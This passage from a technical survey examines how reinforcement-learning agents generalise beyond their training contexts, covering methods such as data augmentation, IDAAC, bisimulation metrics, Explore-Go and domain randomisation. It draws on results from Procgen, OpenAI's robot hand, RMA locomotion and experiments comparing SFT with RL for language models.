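Training on varied physics gave no clear benefit, even when the test used the same spread of physics. That test met both of Kirk and colleagues' conditions, so meeting them was not enough to improve on training in a single context. This is possibly because the policy had no memory and could not observe the physics parameters, so it had to learn one compromise for all of them. The varied task was also harder to learn, with an average training return of 2,445, compared with 3,129 in a single context. Across all five of Zhao and colleagues' tasks, however, varied training generally helped.

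More recent evidence is also mixed. In Chapman and colleagues' 2025 experiments, domain randomisation helped near the training context but often not far from it. This is consistent with the older finding that extrapolation is harder than interpolation. The claim that varied training is enough for interpolation depends more on the task and on what the policy can observe.

Zhao and colleagues also found in 2019 that networks with 16 units per layer often generalised better than networks with 64, whereas Song and colleagues found that wider and deeper networks often did better. Zhao's study changed physics and noise, while Song's changed irrelevant observations, so a network that is good at ignoring one kind of change may not cope well with another.

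Training returns were a poor guide to which variant of PPO would generalise best. Zhao and colleagues compared seven variants on five tasks. In four of the tasks, variants with higher training returns tended to generalise worse to changed physics, with correlations between −0.42 and −0.63. In the fifth, a double pendulum, the correlation was 0.32. Each correlation is uncertain because it is based on only seven variants.

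### Showing the context to the agent

If a policy does badly because it has to compromise between contexts, telling it which context it is in might help. *Contextualize Me* (Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues, 2022) describes CARL, a software library for testing this. CARL adds adjustable contexts, mostly physical properties such as gravity, mass and friction, to well-known tasks. For example, the ground under a robot can have the friction of grass, concrete or ice. The experimenter chooses the training and test distributions separately and decides whether the agent sees the context.

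A context can be useful even if it does not fully describe the physics. Benjamins and colleagues give the example of a robot whose joints become stiffer with wear. The controller can use the amount of friction to decide how much extra force to apply, even though friction alone does not determine exactly how the robot will move. In an empty grid, an agent told whether the goal lies to the left or the right can choose its first step correctly, although the goal's position has no effect on where each step takes the agent.

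In the first experiments with the library, reported in *CARL* (2021), learning became harder as the context varied more. Showing agents the context could make training easier and improve generalisation. Agents could do well in new contexts from the training distribution, but they failed outside it.

An agent that observes the context still has to extrapolate. If it has trained with friction between 0.5 and 1, it can observe a value of 1.5, but it has never learned what to do at that value. Beukman and colleagues compared four designs in 2023 that all observed the context, but the designs' scores differed widely when most of the test values lay outside the training range.

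### Factors that nobody thought to vary

An experimenter has to notice that the coin is always in the same place before thinking to move it. CoinRun's ordinary test levels could not reveal the problem, because the coin was at the far right in those too. Song and colleagues suspected the scoreboard in *Sonic* only after examining what influenced a trained agent. Covering the scoreboard still left the agent with other clues, such as the clouds.

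Testing one factor at a time can also miss failures that depend on a combination of factors. An engineer who started with friction and gravity both at 1 and changed only one at a time would never detect that the box-pushing agent had learned the wrong rule. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical as the number of factors grows.

The factors in a simulator are parameters that someone has written into the program, but Zhao and colleagues argue that it is generally impossible to predict and accurately model all the conditions an agent might meet in the real world. *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) found that even in a custom version of the Atari game *Amidar*, agents could fail after plausible changes that nobody had designed to trick them. A designer who has tested mass, wind, friction and gravity knows how the agent responds to those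 four factors over the ranges tested. If the deployed robot meets a loose cable or a wet sensor, the designer has no test result for it and may not have known it was a factor.

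## Benchmark comparisons of methods that learn invariances

Moving the coin in 2% of CoinRun's training levels was an easy remedy, but only researchers who already suspected that the coin's position mattered would have known to try it. Methods that learn invariances are supposed to help when nobody knows which factor to vary. Researchers compare them on shared benchmarks, where every method is trained in the same contexts and given the same test. To be worth using, a method has to beat ordinary training. It also has to compete with the simpler remedies of training on more contexts and randomly altering the training images.

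### More training levels

Cobbe and colleagues' Procgen experiments from 2019 show how badly an agent can do when its training has too little variety. In one experiment, agents played the same sequence of levels in every episode, moving on only when they completed a level. They became competent at the first several levels of most games but rarely got past the twentieth. When the researchers drew the sequence at random instead, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game's levels in general.

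Training on up to 10,000 levels closed the generalisation gap. In many games, once the training set passed a certain size, agents also scored higher on their training levels as the set grew. Cobbe and colleagues think the easier levels in a large set prepare the agent for the harder ones. Larger networks also did better on new levels, while the smallest network tested almost completely failed to learn.

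A game generator can easily produce 10,000 levels, but training in that many homes or hospitals is harder. Most comparisons therefore fix the number of training contexts at a few hundred and measure which method generalises best from them.

### Data augmentation

Data augmentation means altering the training inputs at random in ways that should not affect the right answer. A designer might crop an image, shift it by a few pixels or change its colours. For an image $x$ and an alteration $t$, the aim is a policy for which

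$$\pi(\cdot\,|\,t(x))=\pi(\cdot\,|\,x).$$

This has the same form as the definition of invariance to a factor, but the designer chooses the invariance. The network still has to learn it from examples, so it may fail on images unlike those in training.

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) describes augmentation as "feature removal". Augmentation improves performance in new contexts if the designer happens to choose alterations that cancel the spurious features, but an unlucky choice removes something the agent needs. Mirroring is a standard alteration in image classification because a mirrored photograph of a cow still shows a cow. Mirroring a CoinRun level, however, moves the coin to the left, so an agent that acts the same way in both versions will run away from the coin in one of them.

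### IDAAC and elapsed time

IDAAC penalises a policy's internal encoding for revealing how much of the episode has passed. Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, use two levels of the Procgen game Ninja to explain why this information is a problem. The levels look the same at the start apart from their backgrounds and colours, and the best move in both is to go right. A trained agent finishes one in 24 steps and the other in 50, and earns 10 points at the end of each. With a discount factor of 0.99, the starting positions are therefore worth 7.9 and 6.1.

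PPO's critic therefore has to give two different value estimates for essentially the same scene, which it can do only by memorising each level's background. In standard PPO for images, the policy and the critic share most of a network, so the policy can also use whatever the critic memorises.

Raileanu and Fergus gave the policy and the critic separate networks. A policy network trained alone learns poorly, so they also trained it to predict the advantage of each action, which is the extra return from taking that action instead of following the current policy. The advantage depends much less on the length of the level than the value predicted by the critic does. This part of the method is called DAAC.

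IDAAC adds a second network, the discriminator, that receives the encodings of two observations from one episode and estimates the probability $D$ that the first observation came earlier. The discriminator trains to get the order right, while the policy's encoder trains to minimise

$$L_E=-\tfrac12\log D-\tfrac12\log(1-D).$$

This loss is smallest when $D=1/2$, which means that the discriminator can only guess.

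These are average scores from 2021 on all 16 Procgen games, after 25 million steps on 200 easy levels. Each score is a percentage of PPO's score on the same set of levels:

| Method | Main idea | Training levels | Test levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | ordinary training | 100 | 100 |
| Rand-FM | random filters on the images | 88 | 78 |
| PLR | choosing levels by how much the agent can still learn from them | 107 | 128 |
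| UCB-DrAC | data augmentation | 119 | 140 |
| PPG | mostly separate training of policy and critic | 145 | 152 |
| DAAC | separate networks, with predicted advantages | 131 | 162 |
| IDAAC | DAAC with the penalty on elapsed time | 132 | 164 |

Data augmentation clearly beat ordinary training, and DAAC beat data augmentation. The explicit invariance that IDAAC adds to DAAC contributed very little. IDAAC's unrounded test score was only 1.4 points above DAAC's, and both scores varied by about 6 points between runs. With ten runs each, chance would often produce a difference of that size. Most of IDAAC's advantage over PPO must come from the changes it shares with DAAC.

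Random filters helped a lot in the jumping task, but here they made agents perform worse than PPO. This fits Agarwal and colleagues' finding that the filters can remove colours the agent needs, although an average over 16 games is not enough to show that this was the cause.

Averaging scores relative to PPO also gives great weight to any game in which PPO did badly. In the eight games for which Zisselman and colleagues published scores, IDAAC beat PPO by an average of 93%. In BigFish it scored more than six times as much as PPO, and without that game the average improvement falls to 29%.

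### Bisimulation and DBC

The designers of IDAAC decided in advance that elapsed time should not matter. A more ambitious approach is to work out from rewards and consequences which details matter. Two states are bisimilar if every action earns the same reward in both and leads with the same probabilities to states that are themselves bisimilar. A bisimulation metric turns this into a distance:

$$d(s_i,s_j)=\max_a\Big[(1-c)\,|R(s_i,a)-R(s_j,a)|+c\,W\big(P(\cdot|s_i,a),P(\cdot|s_j,a)\big)\Big].$$

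$W$ is again the Wasserstein distance, measured with $d$ itself, and $c$ sets the weight given to the future. The distance between two images of a robot in the same pose in front of different videos is zero. Agarwal and colleagues' policy similarity metric has the same structure but compares the best actions instead of the rewards.

Computing this metric exactly is impractical for images. Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, approximated it in a method called Deep Bisimulation for Control, or DBC. It takes pairs of observations from past experience, encodes them as $z_i$ and $z_j$, and adjusts the encoder to reduce

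$$\Big(\|z_i-z_j\|_1-|r_i-r_j|-\gamma W_2(\hat P_i,\hat P_j)\Big)^2.$$

Here $r_i$ and $r_j$ are the observed rewards, and $\hat P_i$ and $\hat P_j$ are a learned model's predictions of the next encodings. The loss drops the maximum over actions because DBC compares the states only under the agent's current behaviour. This makes training computationally practical but weakens the metric. For example, before the agent has found any reward, the loss is zero for an encoder that gives every observation the same encoding.

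Zhang and colleagues prove that if the encoder merges states within a distance $\epsilon$, and its distances are wrong by at most $\mathcal{L}$, the best achievable value changes by at most

$$\frac{2\epsilon+2\mathcal{L}}{(1-\gamma)(1-c)}.$$

With $\gamma$ and $c$ both at 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, distances also lie between 0 and 1, and values lie between 0 and 100. An error of 0.001 in the distances then allows an error of 20 in the value, so the guarantee is useful only if the learned distances are extremely accurate.

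In 2020, DBC beat methods that learn to reconstruct the image on simulated robot tasks with natural videos playing in the background. An agent trained with moving coloured circles behind the robot also coped with natural videos. In a driving simulator, DBC succeeded on 24% of 100-metre drives, against 17% for DeepMDP and 12% for soft actor-critic (SAC). SAC is a standard algorithm for continuous control, and DeepMDP adds training to predict rewards and the next encoded state. The main comparison on the robot tasks left out SAC, so it did not show that DBC improved on ordinary training.

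### The 2025 comparison of behavioural metrics

Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025) tested this on a much larger scale in *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*, comparing SAC, DeepMDP and five methods that learn a behavioural distance, including DBC, in 370 task configurations. Each observation combined the information the agent needed with noise that changed independently and never affected the reward. The agent received measurements of the robot in 20 tasks and images in 14.

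DBC consistently did worst. SAC and DeepMDP, which learn no behavioural distance, were strong competitors. Two of the newer distance methods did best, SimSR in most tasks with measurements and RAP in most tasks with images.

To find out why SimSR did so well, Luo and colleagues examined six noisy tasks with measurements. SimSR already rescales its encodings to a fixed length, so they tried a similar step, layer normalisation, in every method. These are the averages of their scores for the six tasks, out of a possible 1,000:

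| Method | Learns a behavioural distance? | Without layer normalisation | With layer normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | no | 435 | 546 |
| DeepMDP | no | 364 | 790 |
| DBC | yes | 226 | 312 |
| DBC-normed | yes | 520 | 570 |
| MICo | yes | 411 | 516 |
| RAP | yes | 399 | 491 |
| SimSR | yes | 776 | 772 |

DeepMDP did as well as SimSR once normalisation was added. Both methods also train to predict the next encoded state, and SimSR did much worse without this training. A researcher who had compared SimSR only with DeepMDP without normalisation would have attributed SimSR's lead to its distance measure.

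Returns are an indirect measure of invariance, so Luo and colleagues also measured the encodings. They took an observation, changed only the noise, and recorded the average distance $Pos$ between the two encodings. They compared it with the average distance $Neg$ between encodings of unrelated observations:

$$DF=\frac{Neg-Pos}{Neg+Pos}.$$

An encoder that ignores the noise completely scores 1, and one that places the altered observation three times closer than an unrelated one scores 0.5. Luo and colleagues found that an encoder trained on the distance loss alone filtered out some noise, but less than one trained only to predict the next encoded state. Combining the two losses generally did no better than prediction alone. The gains that remain in this comparison come mostly from prediction and normalisation.

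In 314 of the 370 configurations, the training and test noise came from the same distribution. The other 56 tested agents on new backgrounds, and the results depended heavily on the type of background. Every method did poorly when the background was one still picture in training and another in testing. Agents generalised better from one set of videos to another, especially if the videos were in greyscale, and SAC lost little of its return on new greyscale videos. A still picture never changes during training, so these results agree with Kirk and colleagues' condition that a factor has to vary in training before a policy can learn to ignore it. Greyscale videos had been the usual test of behavioural metrics, although even agents with ordinary training could handle them.

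### Choosing a model without test data

Supervised learning went through a similar reassessment. Its counterpart to this problem is domain generalisation, in which a network trains on several collections of images and must classify images from a new one, such as cartoons after training on photographs. In 2020, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared ordinary training with eight specialised methods on seven benchmarks. The specialised methods included invariant risk minimisation (IRM) and several that match the distribution of representations across contexts. They trained 45,900 networks, using the same data augmentation for every method, except on two benchmarks of handwritten digits, where they used none. No method improved on ordinary training's average accuracy by more than one percentage point.

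A method also needs a way to choose its settings, such as the strength of a penalty, and data from the test context are off limits. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried three ways. They held back some images from every training context, or held back each training context in turn, or broke the rule and used images from the test context. These are the percentages of images classified correctly:

| Data used to choose the settings | Coloured digits, ordinary training | Coloured digits, IRM | All seven sets, ordinary training | All seven sets, IRM |
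|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-back images from the training contexts | 52.0 | 51.8 | 67.0 | 66.0 |
| A held-back training context | 34.2 | 36.3 | 63.8 | 62.9 |
| Images from the test context | 58.5 | 70.2 | 68.9 | 69.2 |

IRM has a large advantage on Arjovsky and colleagues' coloured digits, but only if the researcher uses test data to choose its settings. Colour misleads only in the test context. On held-out images from the training contexts, a network that relies on colour scores 85% and one that relies on shape, the invariant feature, scores 75%, so a researcher using those scores would discard the invariant network. Holding out a whole training context doesn't help, because colour predicts the label better than shape in every training context.

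Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that choosing a model is a learning problem, which requires an assumption about how the test context relates to the training ones. They recommend that researchers treat a method as incomplete until it specifies how to choose its settings. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports that the problem persisted. It describes networks that did well on held-back training images but badly in the test context, and attributes this to spurious correlations in the held-back images.

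Reinforcement learning has the same difficulty. An agent's performance on levels held out from a Procgen training set predicts fairly well how it will perform on new levels from the same generator. In the original CoinRun, however, an agent that only runs to the right would also do well on the held-out levels.

### More states from the same contexts

An agent that can't obtain new contexts can still explore more of the ones it has. Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2024), in *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, illustrate this with a cross-shaped world in which the agent starts at the end of one arm and must move to the centre. Each of the four training contexts has its own starting arm and background colour. An agent that always takes the best route sees each colour with only one correct move, so it can succeed by memorising which colour goes with which move. A PPO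 agent solved all four training contexts but failed when the background was white.

If the agent also visits the other arms, it sees every colour paired with each of the four correct moves, so colour no longer predicts the move but position still does. The extra states don't help the agent earn reward in training, but they work like data augmentation that nobody had to design.

Whether the extra states help directly depends on what Weltevrede and colleagues call reachability. A state is reachable if some policy could encounter it during training. In their main example, Four Rooms, an agent has to find a goal in a grid of four connected rooms. A test that changes only the agent's starting place begins in a reachable state, so the agent could have practised from there. A test with new doorways begins in an unreachable state, because the agent cannot move doorways. In that case, exploration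 can improve performance only indirectly, by breaking spurious correlations.

Exploration can break only correlations that vary across the states an agent can reach. In CoinRun, the coin stays at the far right of a training level however much the agent explores, so exploration offers no obvious way to fix an agent that runs past the coin when it is placed elsewhere.

Exploration has a cost as well. Deep Q-learning (DQN) stores past transitions in a replay buffer and estimates the value of an action partly from its estimates for the next state. When Weltevrede and colleagues added random transitions to the buffer, performance in new contexts improved slightly, but the value estimates became less accurate. Many of these transitions led to states in which the agent had little experience, so its training targets were wrong. Their own method, Explore-Go, avoids this by changing where episodes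 start:

1. At the start of a training episode, explore for a random number of steps and ignore the reward.
2. Treat the state reached as the start of an ordinary episode.
3. Train the main agent only on what happens from then on.

With Explore-Go, the agent practises solving the task from many places, and its value estimates come from real attempts. In Four Rooms, with 200 training contexts and 200 unreachable test contexts, Explore-Go improved the test scores of both DQN and PPO for the same total number of steps. A method that kept exploring throughout training covered more of the training contexts but had larger value errors and generalised less well. Unlike Zisselman and colleagues' ExpGen, Explore-Go does not explore further during the test.

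Weltevrede and colleagues concede that their results do not fully isolate the trade-off between wider coverage and accurate values. Most of their tasks involve reaching a particular place or position. These tasks come from benchmarks other than Procgen, so the scores do not show whether adding Explore-Go to DAAC would help.

### Distilled ensembles and symmetry

Wider coverage can also help after training has ended. In policy distillation, a student network learns to copy the outputs of a trained teacher policy on a set of states. Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2025), in *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, asked why a student sometimes does better than its teacher in new contexts. They recommend averaging the outputs of several students, each distilled on as varied a set of states from the training contexts as possible. In their experiments,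 such an ensemble generalised significantly better than the original agent. The ensemble needs only a fraction of the experience needed to train several agents by reinforcement learning, as LEEP does.

The theory behind these recommendations concerns symmetries, which are transformations of the state that leave the best action unchanged. One example is a robot arm that must reach a goal at the centre of a circle. In the four training contexts, the arm's shoulder sits at 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees around the circle, and in testing it can be at any angle. The full set of rotations is a group $G$, and the four rotations seen in training form a smaller group $B$ inside it. The theory measures how well training covers the symmetry by

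$$\kappa=\max_{g\in G}\min_{b\in B}\|\psi(g)-\psi(b)\|,$$

where $\psi$ turns each rotation into a matrix that acts on the state. In words, $\kappa$ is the distance from the worst test rotation to the nearest training rotation. If a state consists of coordinates that all rotate together, a difference of angle $\theta$ gives a distance of $2\sin(\theta/2)$:

| Training positions of the shoulder | Largest angle to the nearest one | $\kappa$ |
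|---|---|---|
| 1 | 180° | 2 |
| 4, evenly spaced | 45° | 0.77 |
| 8, evenly spaced | 22.5° | 0.39 |

For a suitable ensemble $\bar f$, applying any rotation in $G$ to the state $x$ changes the output by at most $\kappa\,C(x)$, where $C(x)$ does not depend on the rotation. For one special case, this bound makes precise Kirk and colleagues' two conditions, which are that the symmetry must vary in training and that the test rotations must not be far from the training ones.

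The assumptions are strict. The states that the best policy visits across all contexts must be exactly those that the group $G$ generates from some base set, and the states it visits in training must be those that $B$ generates from the same set. The best policy must be invariant to all of $G$, including rotations that never occurred in training. The ensemble must contain infinitely many students, each an infinitely wide network. Weltevrede and colleagues also use a result that converts errors in copying a policy into lost return, and that result requires $\gamma L_T(1+L_\pi)<1$, the same demanding condition that Chapman and colleagues needed. Real ensembles are finite and few real tasks have such exact symmetries, so the support for using the method where these assumptions fail comes from the experiments.

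### Crediting a gain to an invariance

A new Procgen seed changes a level's layout and artwork together, so a higher test score does not show which of the two a method has helped with. For example, if completing a level requires coping with both, and the two kinds of difficulty are independent, an agent that can cope with 90% of new artwork but only 50% of new layouts would complete 45% of new levels. An agent with the opposite strengths would get the same score. A method that raised the first agent's success with layouts to 90% would lift its score to 81%, and so would a method that raised the second agent's success with artwork to 90%.

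Removing one component of a method at a time, as Raileanu and Fergus did, shows which component matters but not which factor it helps with. DAAC's separate networks may stop the policy from relying on backgrounds, as intended. But DAAC also scored 31% more than PPO on the training levels, so part of its lead on new levels may come from playing the games better in general. Procgen's seeds do not let researchers change one factor and keep the others fixed. Luo and colleagues could do this, and so test for invariance directly, because their software generates the noise separately from the robot.

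## Robots and language-model agents tested outside their training contexts

Procgen's test levels come from the same generator as its training levels. But a robot trained in a simulator enters a context that no program generated when it first moves in the real world, and a language model playing an unfamiliar game is in a similar position. Both have usually trained in far more varied contexts than a Procgen agent, so they show how much varied training can help a policy generalise. They are less useful for finding out why it helps, because engineers can seldom change one real-world factor at a time and companies seldom publish their language models' training data.

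### Training in many simulators at once

Domain randomisation trains a network across many versions of a simulator, each with its own colours, masses, friction or delays. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Tobin, Fong and colleagues trained a network to locate objects using only simulated images with random, unrealistic textures. They hoped that with enough variety in the simulator, the network would treat the real world as one more variation. The trained network located real objects to within about 1.5 cm. An object's texture doesn't affect where it is, so the network could learn to ignore texture.

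A robot has to respond to friction, and this case needs a different analysis. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, treat the simulator as a set of $M$ decision processes with the same states and actions but different transitions. One of them, $\mathcal{M}^*$, is the real world, though nobody knows which. Each training episode takes place in one of the $M$ versions, drawn with equal probability, and the agent does not observe which one. Training is assumed to find the policy $\pi_{DR}$ with the highest average return, and this policy may use everything that has happened so far in the episode. The sim-to-real gap is the return it loses compared with the best policy for the real world:

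$$\mathrm{Gap}(\pi)=V^*_{\mathcal{M}^*}-V^{\pi}_{\mathcal{M}^*}.$$

The proof compares $\pi_{DR}$ with any policy that loses at most $C$ in every version. On average $\pi_{DR}$ does at least as well, so its losses across the $M$ versions add up to at most $MC$. No loss can be negative, so its loss in the real world is also at most $MC$. With 100 versions and $C=2$, this guarantees only a loss of at most 200, because a policy trained for the average may do badly in the one version that turns out to be real.

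Chen and colleagues then construct a comparison policy with a small $C$, which explores to learn about its version and acts on what it finds. Let $D$ be the largest expected number of steps that an agent needs to travel between two states, if it takes the fastest route. For episodes of $H$ steps, they prove that

$$\mathrm{Gap}(\pi_{DR})=O\left(D\sqrt{M^3H\log(MH)}\right),$$

where $O$ hides a constant factor. Making the episode four times as long roughly doubles this bound, so the loss per step roughly halves. If every two versions differ by a fixed amount in at least one state and action, the agent can identify its version, and the bound grows only with powers of $\log H$.

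These results depend on memory. In Biedenkapp's two-valued example, an adaptive policy loses at most one point however long the episode is, while a policy that ignores its history loses at least half of the points in one of the two contexts.

They also require that no mistake be permanent. If an agent can enter a state it cannot leave, as when a robot hand drops a cube on the floor, the gap can grow in proportion to $H$.

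The most demanding premise is that one version of the simulator matches the real world. This is a strict form of Kirk and colleagues' nearness condition, and a simulator with only rigid ground does not meet it for a robot that will walk on sand. For factors with continuous values, Chen and colleagues need only a reasonable chance of drawing a version close to the real one, but their bound divides by that chance. If "close" covers a tenth of each factor's range, the bound becomes ten times larger with one factor and ten billion times larger with ten independent factors. Adding factors makes the simulator more likely to cover the real world, but it also makes the guarantee much weaker.

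### OpenAI's cube-solving hand

Engineers have nevertheless randomised many factors at once with some success. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) trained a five-fingered robot hand at OpenAI entirely in simulation. A standard program worked out which faces to turn, and the hand had to carry out the moves without dropping the cube.

The simulator varied object geometry, friction, gravity, delays before an action took effect, slack in the motors and sensor noise. It also added disturbances from random neural networks to stand in for unmodelled physical effects. A separate vision network was trained on images with varied lighting, camera positions, materials and backgrounds.

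In earlier work, OpenAI's engineers had set the range of each factor by hand. Akkaya and colleagues automated this with a procedure they called automatic domain randomisation, or ADR:

1. Start with a single environment, based on measurements of the real robot.
2. Choose one factor at random and set it to the upper or lower end of its current range. Draw the other factors at random from theirs.
3. Measure how well the policy does, and repeat until there are enough results for that end of the range.
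4. If the average is above a high threshold, move that end outwards. If it is below a low threshold, move it inwards.
5. Meanwhile, train the policy on environments drawn from the current ranges.

The factors vary together, so this procedure also covers their combinations and would expose a faulty rule such as $f+g-1$ for pushing boxes.

The vision network provides the clearest evidence that the variety mattered. Randomisation raised its average error in judging the cube's orientation from 4.0° to 6.5° on simulated images, the kind it had trained on, but reduced the error from 128.8° to 7.8° on real ones.

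To test the policies, Akkaya and colleagues first used a simpler task in which the hand turned a block to one target orientation after another. A trial ended after 50 successes, or sooner if the hand dropped the block or ran out of time. These are the average numbers of successes, from 500 simulated trials and 10 real ones for each policy:

| Training | In simulation | On the real hand |
|---|---|---|
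| Ranges set by hand | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| ADR, small | 21.0 | 1.4 |
| ADR, medium | 34.4 | 3.2 |
| ADR, large | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| ADR, XL | 45.0 | 16.0 |
| ADR, XXL | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The small, medium and large policies are snapshots from one training run. The ranges became about 2.7 times as wide on average between the small and the large policy. Longer training also improved the policies, so their higher scores are not due to variety alone. The XL and XXL policies also used more computing power. The fairest comparison is between the large ADR policy and the policy with ranges set by hand, because both trained for the same time with the same settings. They did about equally well in simulation, but the ADR policy had almost five times as many successes on the real hand.

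The simulated test used ranges that the engineers had set by hand, so it tested the policy in the first row on its own training distribution. An earlier policy trained on those ranges had averaged 18.8 successes on the real hand, but only 4.0 after the engineers modified the robot and the simulator. Ranges tuned to one machine may not cover even a modified version of it.

The full cube test required 43 successful moves in a row, made up of 26 face turns and 17 flips of the whole cube. The project used about 13,000 years of simulated experience in all, and its best policy trained over several months. That policy averaged 26.8 moves, completing at least half of the sequence in six of ten trials and all of it in two. A policy with ranges set by hand averaged 1.8 moves. The best policy relied on sensors inside the cube to measure how far each face had turned. With cameras alone, it averaged 12.8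 moves and never completed the sequence.

Akkaya and colleagues also put a rubber glove on the hand, tied some of its fingers together, covered it with a blanket and prodded the cube with a plush giraffe. The hand could still complete several moves under each condition, though the researchers did not measure how often. The simulator had no glove, but training had varied friction and geometry, and a glove mainly changes friction and the shape of the fingers. We can therefore describe the glove either as a new factor or as a new value of factors that training had already varied.

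### Evidence that the hand adapted

The policy had a memory, so it could have learned about each environment during a trial. To test this, Akkaya and colleagues ran 10,000 simulated trials of 50 flips. By the end, the policy took about 1.6 seconds less per flip than on its first attempt. They counted only trials in which the policy completed all 50 flips, because otherwise trials in the hardest environments would have ended early and made the later flips look faster.

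A first flip might also be slow because the cube starts in an awkward position. The researchers therefore erased the policy's memory after ten flips and changed nothing else. The next flip took longer, and later flips got faster again. When they disabled a random joint instead, failures rose sharply and then gradually declined, but performance never fully recovered.

They then trained a small network to read the policy's memory and predict whether the cube was larger or smaller than average. It did no better than chance at the start of an episode but was soon right more than 80% of the time. For the block task, accuracy after 4.8 seconds was 68% for the small ADR policy and 83% for the XL policy. Nobody had trained either policy to store the cube's size, but wider variation in training seems to have made that information useful to store.

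### RMA, a robot that infers its context

Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA*, built the ability to infer the context into the design. Their method, Rapid Motor Adaptation, controls a four-legged robot that weighs 12 kg and has no camera:

1. In simulation, train a walking policy that also receives information about its context. Seventeen numbers describe the load and its position, the strength of each motor, the friction and the height of the ground. An encoder compresses them into eight.
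2. Train a second network to predict those eight numbers from the last 50 steps of the robot's movements and actions. The simulated robot acts on the predictions while the network is still learning, so the training data include the results of its mistakes.
3. On the real robot, use the second network's predictions in place of the encoder's output, with no further training.

The eight numbers do not have to describe the context fully. In the box example, an agent that observes only how the box responds cannot tell friction of 0.5 with gravity of 1 from friction of 1 with gravity of 0.5, but it does not need to, because both require the same push.

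For the tests in simulation, Kumar and colleagues used slightly wider ranges than in training. Friction ran from 0.04 to 6.0 instead of 0.05 to 4.5, for example, and loads went up to 7 kg instead of 6. The environment also changed during an episode, on average once every 100 steps in testing and once every 250 in training, so the experiment did not treat the context as fixed. These are the success rates over 3,000 episodes for each method:

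| Method | Success |
|---|---|
| One policy for all contexts, from plain domain randomisation | 62.4% |
| Estimating all 17 numbers | 56.5% |
| RMA without its second network | 52.1% |
| RMA | 73.5% |
| The same policy with the true context | 76.2% |

RMA came within three percentage points of a policy that knew the context. Plain domain randomisation produced a cautious policy that did worse, as one would expect when a single gait has to work on every surface. The scores mix interpolation with mild extrapolation. If the test values were drawn evenly and independently, at most about one test setting in ten would lie inside the training range for every factor.

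### Ground that no simulator varied

In 2021 Kumar and colleagues tested a real walking robot on ground unlike its training terrain, which was uneven but rigid and had no stairs, plants or ground that sinks underfoot. The robot walked through sand, mud and tall grass without a failure. It succeeded in 70% of trials on stairs along a hiking trail and in 80% on piles of cement and pebbles. Indoors it could carry 12 kg, twice the largest load in training, and it crossed an oily sheet with plastic on its feet in 90% of runs. Most of the indoor tests had only five trials, so these percentages are rough.

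These results seem to go beyond Kirk and colleagues' first condition, since sinking ground never varied in training. But the robot cannot see the ground. It senses only its joints, its tilt and whether its feet are touching something, and its second network learns how its movements differ from the ones it commanded. Mud may slow a leg much as a weak motor or a heavy load does, and training covered both of those. This explanation is plausible, but the outdoor trials could not test it, because each new surface changed many things at once. Kumar and colleagues report that sudden drops on stairs still caused failures, as did rocks that blocked several legs.

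In Chapman and colleagues' 2025 simulations, randomisation often gave no advantage far from the training context, which is a reason not to expect such success on every new surface.

### Changing the rules for a language model

In pretraining, a large language model learns to continue text from a huge collection of documents. Developers then train it further. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce example answers. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers and receives rewards for the good ones. When the model acts as an agent, the context may be a set of rules, a website or a game.

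Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with reinforcement learning (RL) by training Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a model that accepts text and images, under one rule and testing it under another. In their card game, the model must combine four cards to make 24, using each card once. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test.

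Suppose the cards are a king, a nine, a four and an ace, which counts as 1. The training rule counts the king as 10, so $10+9+4+1=24$ is correct. The test rule counts the king as 13, so that answer is wrong, and a correct one is $4\times9+1-13=24$. The prompt stated the rule each time, so the model could observe its context. But the rule never changed during training, so a model that ignored it would have scored just as well in training.

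The other task was to follow directions through a city. In training the model chose among compass directions, such as north or southeast, and in the test it had to use relative ones, such as left or slightly right. These are the scores under the new rules, as the percentage of card hands solved and of navigation steps chosen correctly:

| Task | Before training | After reinforcement learning | After SFT |
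|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, described in text | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Cards, shown as images | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Navigation, described in text | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Navigation, with images | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |

Reinforcement learning improved every score, while supervised fine-tuning (SFT) lowered them all. The largest difference came from SFT on compass directions, which took the model from choosing the right relative direction 80.8% of the time to almost never doing so. The gains from reinforcement learning were smaller than that loss, and the model still failed on about 85% of the card hands after reinforcement learning.

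According to Kirk and colleagues' first condition, both methods should have failed because the rule never varied in training. The column of scores before training suggests why reinforcement learning succeeded. The model had already learned something about relative directions during pretraining, so it had learned from far more contexts than the ones Chu and colleagues chose. Reinforcement learning preserved this ability and built on it.

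Chu and colleagues began reinforcement learning from a model that had already had some supervised fine-tuning, which they found necessary to make its answers follow a consistent format. They also let the model revise its answer after feedback from a checking program, and allowing more attempts improved generalisation. Part of the model's success under new rules may therefore have come from correcting mistakes within the episode.

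### Is it the method or the data?

Later studies have disputed the title's claim. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) attributes much of SFT's failure to generalise to training prompts that always gave the same instructions. A model can fit such data without attending to the instructions. With varied instructions during training, SFT generalised well to new ones and did no worse on the original task. This remedy resembles moving the coin in a small share of CoinRun's levels.

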